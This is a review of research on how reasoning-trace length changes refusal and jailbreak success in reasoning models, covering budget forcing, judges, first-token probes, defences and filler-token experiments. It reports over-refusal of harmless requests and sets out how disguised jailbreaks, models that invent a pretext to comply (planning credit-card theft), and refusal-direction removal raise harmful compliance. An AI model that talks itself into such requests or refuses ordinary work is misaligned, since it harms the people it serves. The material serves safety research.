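# Why reasoning length changes model safety: rival explanations and the experiments that would separate them

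## Reasoning length and refusal: the conflicting results to be explained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. In the trace, the model may restate the request, try one approach, drop it and return to an earlier step. A marker separates the trace from the answer. OpenAI's o1 made such models widely known in 2024, mainly because longer reasoning gave better results in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, shows its trace to the user, while OpenAI hides its models' traces. According to OpenAI's documentation, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

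Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, and how often the models refuse changes with the length of the trace. Studies disagree about the direction of this length effect. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that o1 models resisted many attacks better the longer they reasoned. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that DeepSeek's smaller models became safer as their traces got shorter. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, found that both shorter and longer traces than usual improved safety.

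### Changing the length of a trace

The crudest way to vary reasoning length is to turn thinking off. With an open model, a researcher can insert an empty reasoning trace so that the model goes straight to the answer. Commercial services offer a setting for this, but only on some models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, and according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, users can disable thinking on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but not on Claude Fable 5.1.

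A token limit restricts how much a model thinks without turning thinking off. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives an example with a 10,000-token thinking budget for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's cap covers the reasoning and the answer together, so a low cap can end the response before the answer begins, leaving a safety researcher no answer to score.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, a way to control the length of a model's reasoning, in *s1*, a paper about mathematics and science questions. To shorten a trace, the researcher inserts the end-of-reasoning marker early, and the model gives the best answer it has. To lengthen one, the software blocks the marker whenever the model is about to write it, and can add the word "Wait" in its place. In one example, a model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop; after "Wait" it rereads the question, counts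 again and answers three. Budget forcing raised their model's score on a competition mathematics test from 50 to 57 percent. The gains flattened out after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) separates two versions of the method. In one, the researcher chooses how many times to add "Wait", and the total length varies. In the other, the software keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens, and only this version gives every trace the same length.

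Most current closed models offer an effort setting instead, with named levels that run from "none" to "max" in OpenAI's case. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance". At the low level Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and at the highest level it always thinks, with no constraint on depth. Two requests at the same level can therefore produce traces of very different length, so comparing effort levels compares how much a model tends to think, without fixing the length of any trace.

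### Attack success and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, usually measured with requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Researchers need both rates because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

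Models that comply with fewer harmful prompts often refuse more harmless ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models on deliberately difficult prompts, including harmless ones that look suspicious. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9 percent of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0 percent of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5 percent and refused 44.9 percent.

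Two sets of harmful prompts recur in this literature. StrongReject contains a little over 300 plain requests for things that a model's policy forbids. WildJailbreak contains disguised requests that language models wrote using tactics from real users' attempts to get around safety training. Because there are thousands of long responses to grade, researchers use another model as the judge, and the choice of judge affects the results. Jiang and colleagues chose Llama-Guard after it matched human labels on 88.2 percent of 272 test responses. Chen and colleagues tried two judges and reported a difference of around 10 percent between them. They also count any failure to refuse as a successful attack, while Jiang and colleagues report the share of responses that the judge labels safe. Small differences between papers therefore mean little, even when the model and the prompts are the same.

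### The SafeChain experiment

Jiang and colleagues took six models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the traces of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model at four lengths:

- ZeroThink supplies an empty trace.
- LessThink opens the trace with one fixed sentence, to the effect that the model can answer without thinking much.
- The default leaves the model alone.
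- MoreThink blocks the closing marker, with "Wait" as an optional addition, until it has done so ten times or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens.

The table gives the percentage of safe responses, so higher is better and the remainder corresponds roughly to the attack success rate.

| Model and prompts | ZeroThink | LessThink | Default | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, StrongReject | 95.2 | 71.2 | 19.2 | 31.0 |
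| 7B, StrongReject | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| 8B, StrongReject | 99.7 | 98.1 | 46.6 | 61.3 |
| 14B, StrongReject | 99.7 | 99.4 | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| 32B, StrongReject | 99.7 | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 |
| 70B, StrongReject | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 |
| 1.5B, WildJailbreak | 92.8 | 68.4 | 48.8 | 61.2 |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 89.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 96.8 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
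| 14B, WildJailbreak | 97.6 | 81.2 | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 98.8 | 92.4 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| 70B, WildJailbreak | 98.8 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

Safety is lowest at the default in every row, but removing the trace and prolonging it helped by very different amounts. Removing it brought nearly every model close to complete safety on the plain requests and to about 90 percent or better on the disguised ones. The evidence that prolonging it makes these models safer comes mainly from StrongReject, where the gains ranged from 6 to 32 percentage points and were largest in the three largest models. On WildJailbreak, prolonging it added 12 points for the smallest model but only 1.6 to 6.4 for the rest, and 1.6 points is four of the test's 250 prompts.

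Jiang and colleagues offer separate guesses about why models are safer with no reasoning trace and with a very long one. With no trace, they suggest, the model has no opportunity to write unsafe thoughts that lead to an unsafe answer, and it falls back on what they call its instinct for safety. With a very long trace, the model has room to review and correct what it has written. In one of their examples, a model asked for napalm recipes begins by listing household gelling agents. After a series of interruptions, it treats that list as a mistake and refuses.

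Jiang and colleagues have some evidence that thoughts and answers are linked. When they scored the trace and the answer in each StrongReject response separately, about 61 percent of the unsafe traces were followed by unsafe answers, against about 4 percent of the safe ones. But this is a correlation, and a disposition that exists before the trace starts could produce both the unsafe trace and the unsafe answer. This is more plausible because Ri and colleagues found that a model's internal state at the first token of the trace already largely predicts whether it will refuse or comply. Jiang and colleagues also observed that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones, but this is even weaker evidence, since instructions take more words than a refusal.

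The table is hard to read as a result about length for two more reasons. First, the settings change the wording of the trace as well as its length. LessThink inserts a sentence that announces an answer, and "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider. Second, the experiment used only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether ZeroThink made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or made them refuse more of everything. Settling that would require measuring the over-refusal rate at each length.

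### Cutting the trace step by step

Chen and colleagues filled in the results between no trace and a moderate one. Their paper is mainly about PreSafe, a training method meant to make a model reach a safety decision before it starts to reason. To support the method, they measured attack success in the 7B, 8B and 14B DeepSeek models with the trace limited to 1,024 tokens, then to progressively fewer, down to single digits and finally to none.

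On StrongReject, the attack success rate fell steadily in all three models as the trace got shorter, and was lowest with thinking off. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped sharply only as the trace length approached zero. (Chen and colleagues first call the correlation between length and safety positive, but the results they then describe show a negative one.) In a separate comparison, turning thinking off lowered the 7B model's attack success rate from 70.9 to 3.1 percent on StrongReject and from 79.6 to 24.8 percent on WildJailbreak.

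Thirty-two tokens is a sentence or two, so for disguised requests, the presence of any reasoning trace seems to matter more than its length. SafeChain's LessThink results suggest the same for the smaller models. Adding a single sentence of reasoning lowered the 7B model's safety rate from 89.2 to 64.0 percent on WildJailbreak, but only from 99.7 to 94.2 percent on StrongReject. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to more adaptive attacks in WildJailbreak. Switching thinking off is not a practical remedy, because it cut the 7B model's score on a mathematics competition from 50.0 to 19.3 percent.

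These measurements are compatible with the MoreThink result, since they stop at 1,024 tokens and MoreThink pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped by itself. Together, the two studies suggest that attack success rises as the trace grows from nothing to its natural length, then falls somewhat when the model is forced to keep reasoning.

The second half of that curve is doubtful. Ri and colleagues cut the traces of their four open models to fractions of their natural length and also extended them beyond it, measuring both error rates at each step. In most of the models, compliance with both harmful and harmless requests rose as traces approached their natural length, though GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Forcing the models past their natural stopping point changed little. This may depend on the method, because Ri and colleagues blocked the closing marker and let the model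 carry on, without adding "Wait". If that word prompts the correction, part of MoreThink's gain comes from content rather than length. Because compliance with harmful and harmless requests moved together, the change looks like a shift in the model's willingness to answer rather than an improvement in its judgement.

### Four explanations

Intent inference is the explanation that a longer reasoning trace gives the model room to work out what a request is for and which rule applies to it. If this is correct, attacks should succeed less often as the trace grows, especially when the request hides its purpose.

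According to the loophole-search explanation, longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a justification for complying, so attack success should rise with reasoning length.

The out-of-distribution drift explanation is that a long trace puts the model in conditions its safety training did not cover. It too predicts that attacks succeed more often as the trace gets longer. In the version called dilution, the harmful request loses influence as other text accumulates after it.

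According to the extra-computation explanation, added tokens help because the network performs another round of calculation for each one, regardless of its content. If so, attack success should fall as reasoning gets longer, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler tokens should lower it just as much.

Intent inference, loophole search and drift are explanations of what goes right or wrong during a long trace. Extra computation concerns a different question: whether the effect depends on the written words or only on the computation behind them. This question arises for intent inference in particular, because a model might work out the purpose of a request by writing about it, or in its internal activations while it writes something else. If filler tokens lowered attack success, better intent inference could still be the reason.

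Several of the explanations can also be true at once. Longer reasoning might expose the purpose of one request and supply an excuse for complying with another. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, a longer trace turns 20 from compliance to refusal and 15 from refusal to compliance. Attack success falls by only five points, although 35 outcomes changed. This could explain the dip in the SafeChain table, if models tend to find excuses early in a trace and reconsider later. Loophole search and drift both predict the steady slope that Chen and colleagues found on StrongReject. The direction of the length effect is therefore not enough to tell the explanations apart, even where studies agree on it. Separating them requires interventions for which they predict different results.

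Researchers use "loophole" in two senses. Zaremba and colleagues use it for gaps that an attacker finds in an ambiguous policy. If someone asks for help with plagiarism, for example, human judges may disagree about whether a response gives general information or usable assistance. In some of these settings, attackers kept finding phrasings that worked, and their success rate did not decline as the model reasoned for longer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes excuses that a model produces with no attacker involved. Given a plain request for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, a model generated the assumption that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Loophole search concerns only this second kind. An ambiguous policy can explain why longer reasoning fails to help, since even a careful reader might not know what the policy forbids, but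 it gives no reason to expect longer reasoning to do harm.

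## Whether the refusal decision is made before the reasoning starts

Intent inference, loophole search and drift all attribute the length effect to what happens in the reasoning trace. Under early commitment, the model largely decides whether to refuse before the trace begins or just after it does. If this is correct, most of the trace has no influence on refusal, and the other three explanations can account for little of the length effect. A passage that weighs the user's purpose or excuses the request would only be commentary on a decision the model had already made.

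Models do not make every refusal decision before they start reasoning. If they did, they would refuse the same requests at every trace length, and the models in the length experiments did not. It is still unclear how much they decide early, and on which prompts.

### Longer traces on harder prompts

Reasoning length can correlate with a model's safety without affecting it. This selection problem arises when researchers compare long and short traces that a model produced by itself, because the traces usually come from different prompts, and a prompt can influence both the length of the trace and the outcome. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a small model to reason about safety and measured its traces by topic. The traces averaged 290 tokens on requests for hate speech, 306 on requests for help with crimes, 372 on potentially inappropriate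 topics and 457 on requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional. If such a model refuses the requests for hate speech and answers the requests for advice, longer traces will correlate with compliance even if length has no effect. Including harmless requests adds to the problem, because the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models covered in *ThinkSafe* (2026) gave them consistently longer responses than harmful ones.

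The same problem arises in mathematics and puzzles, where trace length partly reflects difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that five reasoning models tended to produce longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Models make more errors on hard questions, so pooling easy and hard questions would make long traces look harmful even if length had no effect. Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the influence of difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) made this comparison and found that correct attempts still tended to be shorter than incorrect ones. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found the same pattern across ten models.

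Safety researchers can avoid the selection problem by running every prompt at every length, as Jiang et al., Chen et al. and Ri et al. did. Comparing traces whose length varies naturally on one prompt is less reliable, because the outcome may determine the length. A model that has started to comply still has to plan its answer, so it has more left to write than one that has decided to refuse.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

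The main evidence for early commitment comes from Ri and colleagues. They ran Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning trace. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that state whether the final answer would be a refusal.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. This is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the probe gave yes-or-no predictions, it was right 76 to 88 percent of the time, averaged over refusals and compliances. A classifier that used only the first written word did little better than chance, so the information lay in the model's internal state. This information was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply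 just before the model began to write. The separation between refusals and compliances then fell through the middle of the trace and recovered at the end, whereas *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a late drop in the refusal signal of poorly aligned models.

To find out how early a reasoning trace determines whether the model refuses, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight traces per prompt. They cut each trace at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length and drew eight final answers from every cut. They measured how much the eight answers disagreed with continuation variance, 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. It is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly, and eight fair coin tosses would average 0.875. With 20 percent of the trace in place, continuation variance was already below 0.2, about what a constant split of 95 to 5 would give, and it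 fell further as the traces grew.

Ri and colleagues measured continuation variance by cutting the trace and asking for an answer at once, so a low value means only that the model would answer consistently if it stopped there. After a cut at the 20 percent mark, the rest of the trace could still change the answer. For example, if all eight answers comply at that point and all eight refuse at the end, continuation variance is zero both times. Some answers do change as the trace continues, since compliance in most of the four models kept rising as traces approached their natural length.

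They also compared 32 responses to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with thinking off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly moved towards compliance and GPT-OSS-20B towards refusal. None of the four became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

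Traces can look more deliberative than they are, and deliberation that affects the answer is rare in these models, though it does occur. For 500 prompts, three other language models labelled each sentence of the trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Only 15 to 34 percent of traces contained a switch between refusal and compliance. For each switch, Ri and colleagues drew 100 answers from the trace cut just before it and 100 from the trace cut just after. Between 71 and 92 percent of the switches had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95 percent of the answers already agreed. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction of the switch 87 to 98 percent of the time.

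Forcing these models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little. This also fits early commitment, but the same result would appear if the outcome were settled at any point before the reasoning would naturally end.

### The same prompt with different traces

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five existing test sets. For the analysis of variance, they added 500 borderline prompts because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the original collection. Each of four models wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. A judge model scored each answer from 0, a refusal, to 1, a specific and convincing response to the request. If a model settles the outcome before it writes anything, an answer's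 score shouldn't depend on which trace it follows.

The reasoning trace did matter. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, first across all answers to a prompt and then across answers that share a trace.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers sharing a trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

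Part of this fall would appear even if traces made no difference, because a small sample often misses a rare outcome. Suppose any answer to some prompt has a one-in-ten chance of complying, whatever trace came before it. Five answers will all be refusals 59 percent of the time, but twenty-five will all be refusals only 7 percent of the time, so the groups of five look more consistent. Sample size can't explain the near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B, or the prompts on which different traces lead to opposite results. When DeepSeek's 8B model was asked to teach someone identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues drew ten answers from each of its five traces. Two traces led to full compliance in all ten answers, and the other three led to refusal in all ten.

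They then looked for the point in the trace where such outcomes form. For each of two models, they sampled 32 prompts for which different traces led to very different outcomes but repeated answers from the same trace hardly varied. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and each time had the model regenerate the rest of the trace and the answer. In DeepSeek's 8B model, the variation in outcomes dropped sharply early on, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole trace.

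In the DeepSeek model, small differences in the wording of the opening sentence could reverse the result. For the identity theft request, traces that began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" averaged a score of 0.98 over 15 responses, while traces that began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" averaged 0.00. In most of the other examples, too, the model tends to refuse when the opening describes a person making a request and to comply when the opening treats the task as the model's own. Exceptions include an opening about figuring out how to "educate someone" on the crime, which averaged only 0.18.

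Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same sentences had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek's 7B model. They suggest that both models inherited the association from DeepSeek-R1, and that a model trained to imitate R1's traces may produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't do everything deliberation does. GPT-OSS-20B was instead trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety rules, but it is also larger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

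### Variance between traces and within them

The two studies measured different parts of the same variation. For one prompt, let pⱼ be the share of answers that comply after trace j, and let p be the share that comply over all traces. With equally many answers per trace,

p(1 − p) = the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + the variance of the pⱼ.

The left side is the total variance for the prompt. The average on the right is the variance within traces, where the same trace leads to different answers. The variance of the pⱼ is the variance between traces. The table applies this decomposition to the identity theft request and to two invented prompts.

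| Prompt | Compliance after each of five traces | Total | Within traces | Between traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft request | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Trace makes no difference | 0.4 after every trace | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Always refused | 0 after every trace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Continuation variance is four times the within-trace part of the variance. It is therefore zero both for the identity theft request, where the choice of trace fully determines the outcome, and for the prompt that the model always refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues' comparison distinguishes these cases because it includes the variation between traces. A model's answer can follow reliably from the first fifth of a trace even if its next attempt at the same prompt opens and ends differently.

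The probe also picks up differences between prompts. Ri and colleagues trained it on one response per prompt, so it never had to distinguish two traces written for the same request. If a model always refused 45 of 100 prompts, always complied with another 45, and complied with the remaining 10 in half of its traces, the total variance in outcomes would be 0.25, with 0.225 between prompts and 0.025 between traces for the same prompt. A probe that used only the model's compliance rate on each prompt would reach an AUROC of 0.995, even if the trace determined every outcome on the ten undecided prompts.

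Reasoning length is most likely to have an effect on undecided prompts. In mathematics and similar tasks, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy varied with trace length mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time, and little on questions that it nearly always or almost never solves.

The number of undecided prompts in a study depends on how the researchers chose the prompts. Ri and colleagues left out most plain harmful requests, which the safer models nearly always refuse, and used 2,000 disguised attacks and 500 expert-written requests on subjects such as weapons and terrorism. Most models refused some of these and complied with others, but Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every prompt, harmful or harmless, which left few close to the boundary. Pooling the harmful and harmless prompts raised the probe's AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.97, perhaps because a probe can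 score well partly by separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately added prompts near the boundary, where different traces are more likely to lead to different outcomes. Their sentence-by-sentence experiment used only prompts on which the outcomes did differ, so it shows that an opening sentence can reverse an outcome but not how often one does. On the full collection, their figure of 0.045 for GPT-OSS-20B fits early commitment well, because it means the model nearly always reached the same outcome whichever trace it wrote.

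### Prediction and cause

Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could make its decision during the reasoning trace even on prompts where it reaches the same decision every time. Similarly, a teacher may know which pupils will solve a long division correctly, but the pupils still need to write out the steps.

Ri and colleagues found that the internal state of DeepSeek's 8B model at the first token already separates later refusals from later compliances, as in their four main models. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the same model responded safely to nearly all plain harmful requests when its reasoning trace was empty, but to fewer than half when it produced its usual trace. The early state indicates which requests the model will comply with, but the model complies with almost none of them without the trace.

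This also limits how far the figure of 70 to 97 percent of prompts with unchanged outcomes generalises. Chen and colleagues found that turning thinking on changed at least two thirds of the StrongReject outcomes for DeepSeek's 7B model. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for these small models, which may be why their refusals so often disappear once they start to reason.

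Ri and colleagues tested existing defences and found more direct evidence that the text of a trace matters. The simplest defence starts the trace with the words "Let's think about safety first". The table gives attack success and over-refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 68.2 | 6.0 → 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 → 30.7 | 21.2 → 49.1 |
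| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 31.9 | 38.5 → 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 → 22.5 | 44.9 → 48.8 |

One short sentence lowered the success rate of attacks on Olmo by 40 percentage points, so the model's state before the reasoning trace can't have determined the outcome on those prompts. But the sentence also made every model refuse more harmless requests (over-refusal). Two other defences, which insert safety checks or reminders during reasoning, either had the same two effects or changed little. None of the nine defences, six of which retrain the model, reduced both attack success and over-refusal in any of the four models. For example, the *ThinkSafe* method of training a model on its own safety traces cut attack success on Qwen3-8B from 86.9 to 30.9 percent but raised over-refusal from 6.0 to 44.6 percent.

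How bad the trade-off was depended on the model. The opening sentence reduced the sum of the two error rates by 11 to 12 points in Qwen3-8B and Olmo, left it unchanged in GPT-OSS-20B and increased it by 18 points in Phi-4-Reasoning. The inserted text also made the traces less deliberative. In Phi-4-Reasoning and Olmo, all three defences that insert text cut the number of changes of stance that affected the answer by well over half.

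The first-token probe might detect how the trace is about to open rather than a decision to refuse. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes on the same internal states to predict the candidate a model was about to mention and its final answer. They tested puzzle solutions at points just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes predicted the next mention 96.6 percent of the time and the final answer 22.1 percent of the time, where chance was 18.6 percent. In the DeepSeek models, the opening sentence can determine the outcome, so a probe that detected only the upcoming opening would still predict refusal. The first-word control doesn't exclude this, because most of the opening sentence is still to come. But in Qwen3-8B, answering multiple-choice questions with thinking on, Han and colleagues found the final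 answer much easier to predict than the next mention.

Interventions on the internal state show that it has some causal effect on refusal, but they do not establish when that effect occurs. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ. Harmful compliance rose in all four models, though less reliably than in models that do not reason, and performance on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 percent. The removal was not limited to the moment before the trace, so it may also have affected the reasoning. PreSafe, Chen and colleagues' method, trains the state before the trace to match a classifier's decision on whether to refuse. It cut attack success on StrongReject from 50.6 to 4.8 percent in DeepSeek's 14B model. But the same training also taught the model to refuse harmful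 requests without reasoning first, so the change in the early state may not have caused the drop.

### Commitment in mathematics and other tasks

In other tasks, how early a model commits depends heavily on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, probes could predict the final answer almost from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began near chance and rose gradually as the model reasoned. Stopping as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, and the answers were about as accurate.

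This evidence suggests that models would commit to a decision early on plain harmful requests, which they can recognise at once, and later on disguised ones. Ri and colleagues used mostly disguised prompts, and refusal was still predictable from the first token, which counts in favour of early commitment. The models may be responding to the surface features of even a disguised request instead of working out its purpose.

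Decisions about actions give mixed results. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether two small reasoning models would call a software tool. Predictions made before the first token of the reasoning trace had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. AUROC dipped early in the trace and returned to nearly 1 by the end, and the early and late predictions agreed more than 80 percent of the time. Pushing the internal state towards or away from a tool call reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new action in its trace. In one example, a model that could only adjust the volume was asked to play a song. It normally declined, but after the push it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

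Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering the model while it reasoned, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of its state before reasoning began. Reasoning also made one model, Qwen3-4B, easier to steer. At the strongest setting on one benchmark, it switched to calling a tool in 62 percent of cases with thinking on and 29 percent with thinking off. If the reasoning only recorded a decision already made, turning thinking on should have made no difference.

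*Why2Speak* (2026) found that a model deciding whether to intervene or abstain committed later. With thinking on, a probe predicted the decision little better than a text-only baseline through most of the trace, then reached an AUROC of 0.976 at the end. With thinking off, the decision was already predictable at the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.997. This may be because a model that can reason first is able to leave the decision open, whereas it must already have decided if it has to answer immediately. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the preferred action gradually became clearer during reasoning and typically settled well before the end.

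Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, the model that appears in both refusal studies, on mathematics, logic and science. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, asked the model for its answer, and identified the decisive sentence, the one that raised the model's confidence most. In GPT-OSS-20B that sentence came 43 to 68 percent of the way through the trace, depending on the test, compared with 13 to 23 percent in a Gemma model. They then altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of cases when the altered numbers came before the decisive sentence, and in 95 percent when they came after it.

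GPT-OSS-20B thus appears to settle on an answer in mathematics much later than it settles on whether to refuse, but the choice of examples exaggerates the contrast. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the cases where it had the answer from the start. Ri and colleagues kept every prompt, including those where the model would have refused or complied in the same way without a trace. When Yamaguchi and colleagues looked only at prompts where the trace made a difference, GPT-OSS-20B's refusals also developed gradually.

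## Extra computation or written content

When a reasoning trace changes whether a model refuses, the cause could be the text of the trace or the computation used to generate it, because a longer trace adds both. A language model passes every token through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model use the internal states of all earlier tokens. Every extra token therefore gives the model another pass through the network before it answers. The model also conditions its answer on the text of the trace, so it treats a sentence such as "this is illegal" much as it would if the user had written it.

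The amount of computation depends only on the number of tokens, not on their content. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) explains that attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, which makes T(T + 1)/2 comparisons for T tokens. Adding M tokens adds MT + M(M + 1)/2 comparisons. A 100-token request therefore takes 5,050 comparisons, and a 300-token trace adds 75,150.

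To separate the computation from the text, researchers put filler tokens where the reasoning would stand, such as a row of dots, a count from 1 to 100 or a fixed list of animal names. The sequence is the same for every question, so it has no information about any of them, but the model still makes a pass for each token. If A is the attack success rate and the filler is as long as the trace, then

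A(trace) − A(empty) = [A(filler) − A(empty)] + [A(trace) − A(filler)].

The first bracket is the effect of the added computation, and the second is the effect of the written content.

Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but unlike written reasoning, it doesn't let the model carry out a longer chain of dependent steps. When a model writes down an intermediate result, the output of the top layer becomes an input to the bottom layer at the next token, and the model can build on it. With filler, the next input is another dot, so a result that forms in the upper layers can't get back to the lower ones.

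### Early filler experiments

The first results were mostly negative and came from models now several generations old. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises this history. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of commercial models with full stops and found no benefit. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, using text such as "a b c d e" before the answer. One reader of the post, discussing GPT-4, suggested that odd filler might help by making the input look strange enough for the model to answer more carefully. Any benefit would then come from the filler acting as a cue rather than from the extra computation.

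In 2024, Goyal and colleagues did better with special pause tokens that the model saw throughout its initial training, though adding them only in later training gave mixed results. Other experiments that year showed that small models could learn to use dots in place of reasoning, but only after task-specific training and only where the steps could run in parallel. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in abstract tokens. Those tokens can carry information in a learned code, so they could not serve as a content-free control.

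Jang and colleagues tested filler without any training by inserting between 16 and 8,192 spaces, full stops, dashes and similar characters into the prompts of models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model had the largest gain, 12.4 percentage points, and the larger models tended to gain less. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to the 20 percent range in almost every case, about what guessing among four options would give.

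This matters for safety experiments because reasoning traces are often longer than that. Jiang and colleagues, for example, prolonged traces that could reach 10,000 tokens. After that much filler, a model might give no usable answer to anything, and its attack success rate would fall for a reason unrelated to safety.

### Filler tokens in newer models

Many newer models do benefit from filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on sums with five to seven nested operations. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The prompt included ten worked examples, and in the filler condition a count from 1 to 100 preceded every answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

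| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 30 points on arithmetic. But its API doesn't let researchers insert text into the response, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have influenced the figure.

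The benefit also depended on the filler and the prompt. In the table, Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting, but all 17 types of filler raised its accuracy on a third task, which was to count the variables in a piece of code. On multiplication, the types of filler that did the most harm when the prompt had no worked examples gave the best results when it had five or ten. The 17 filler sequences were about equally long, so the number of passes through the network can't explain why their effects differed.

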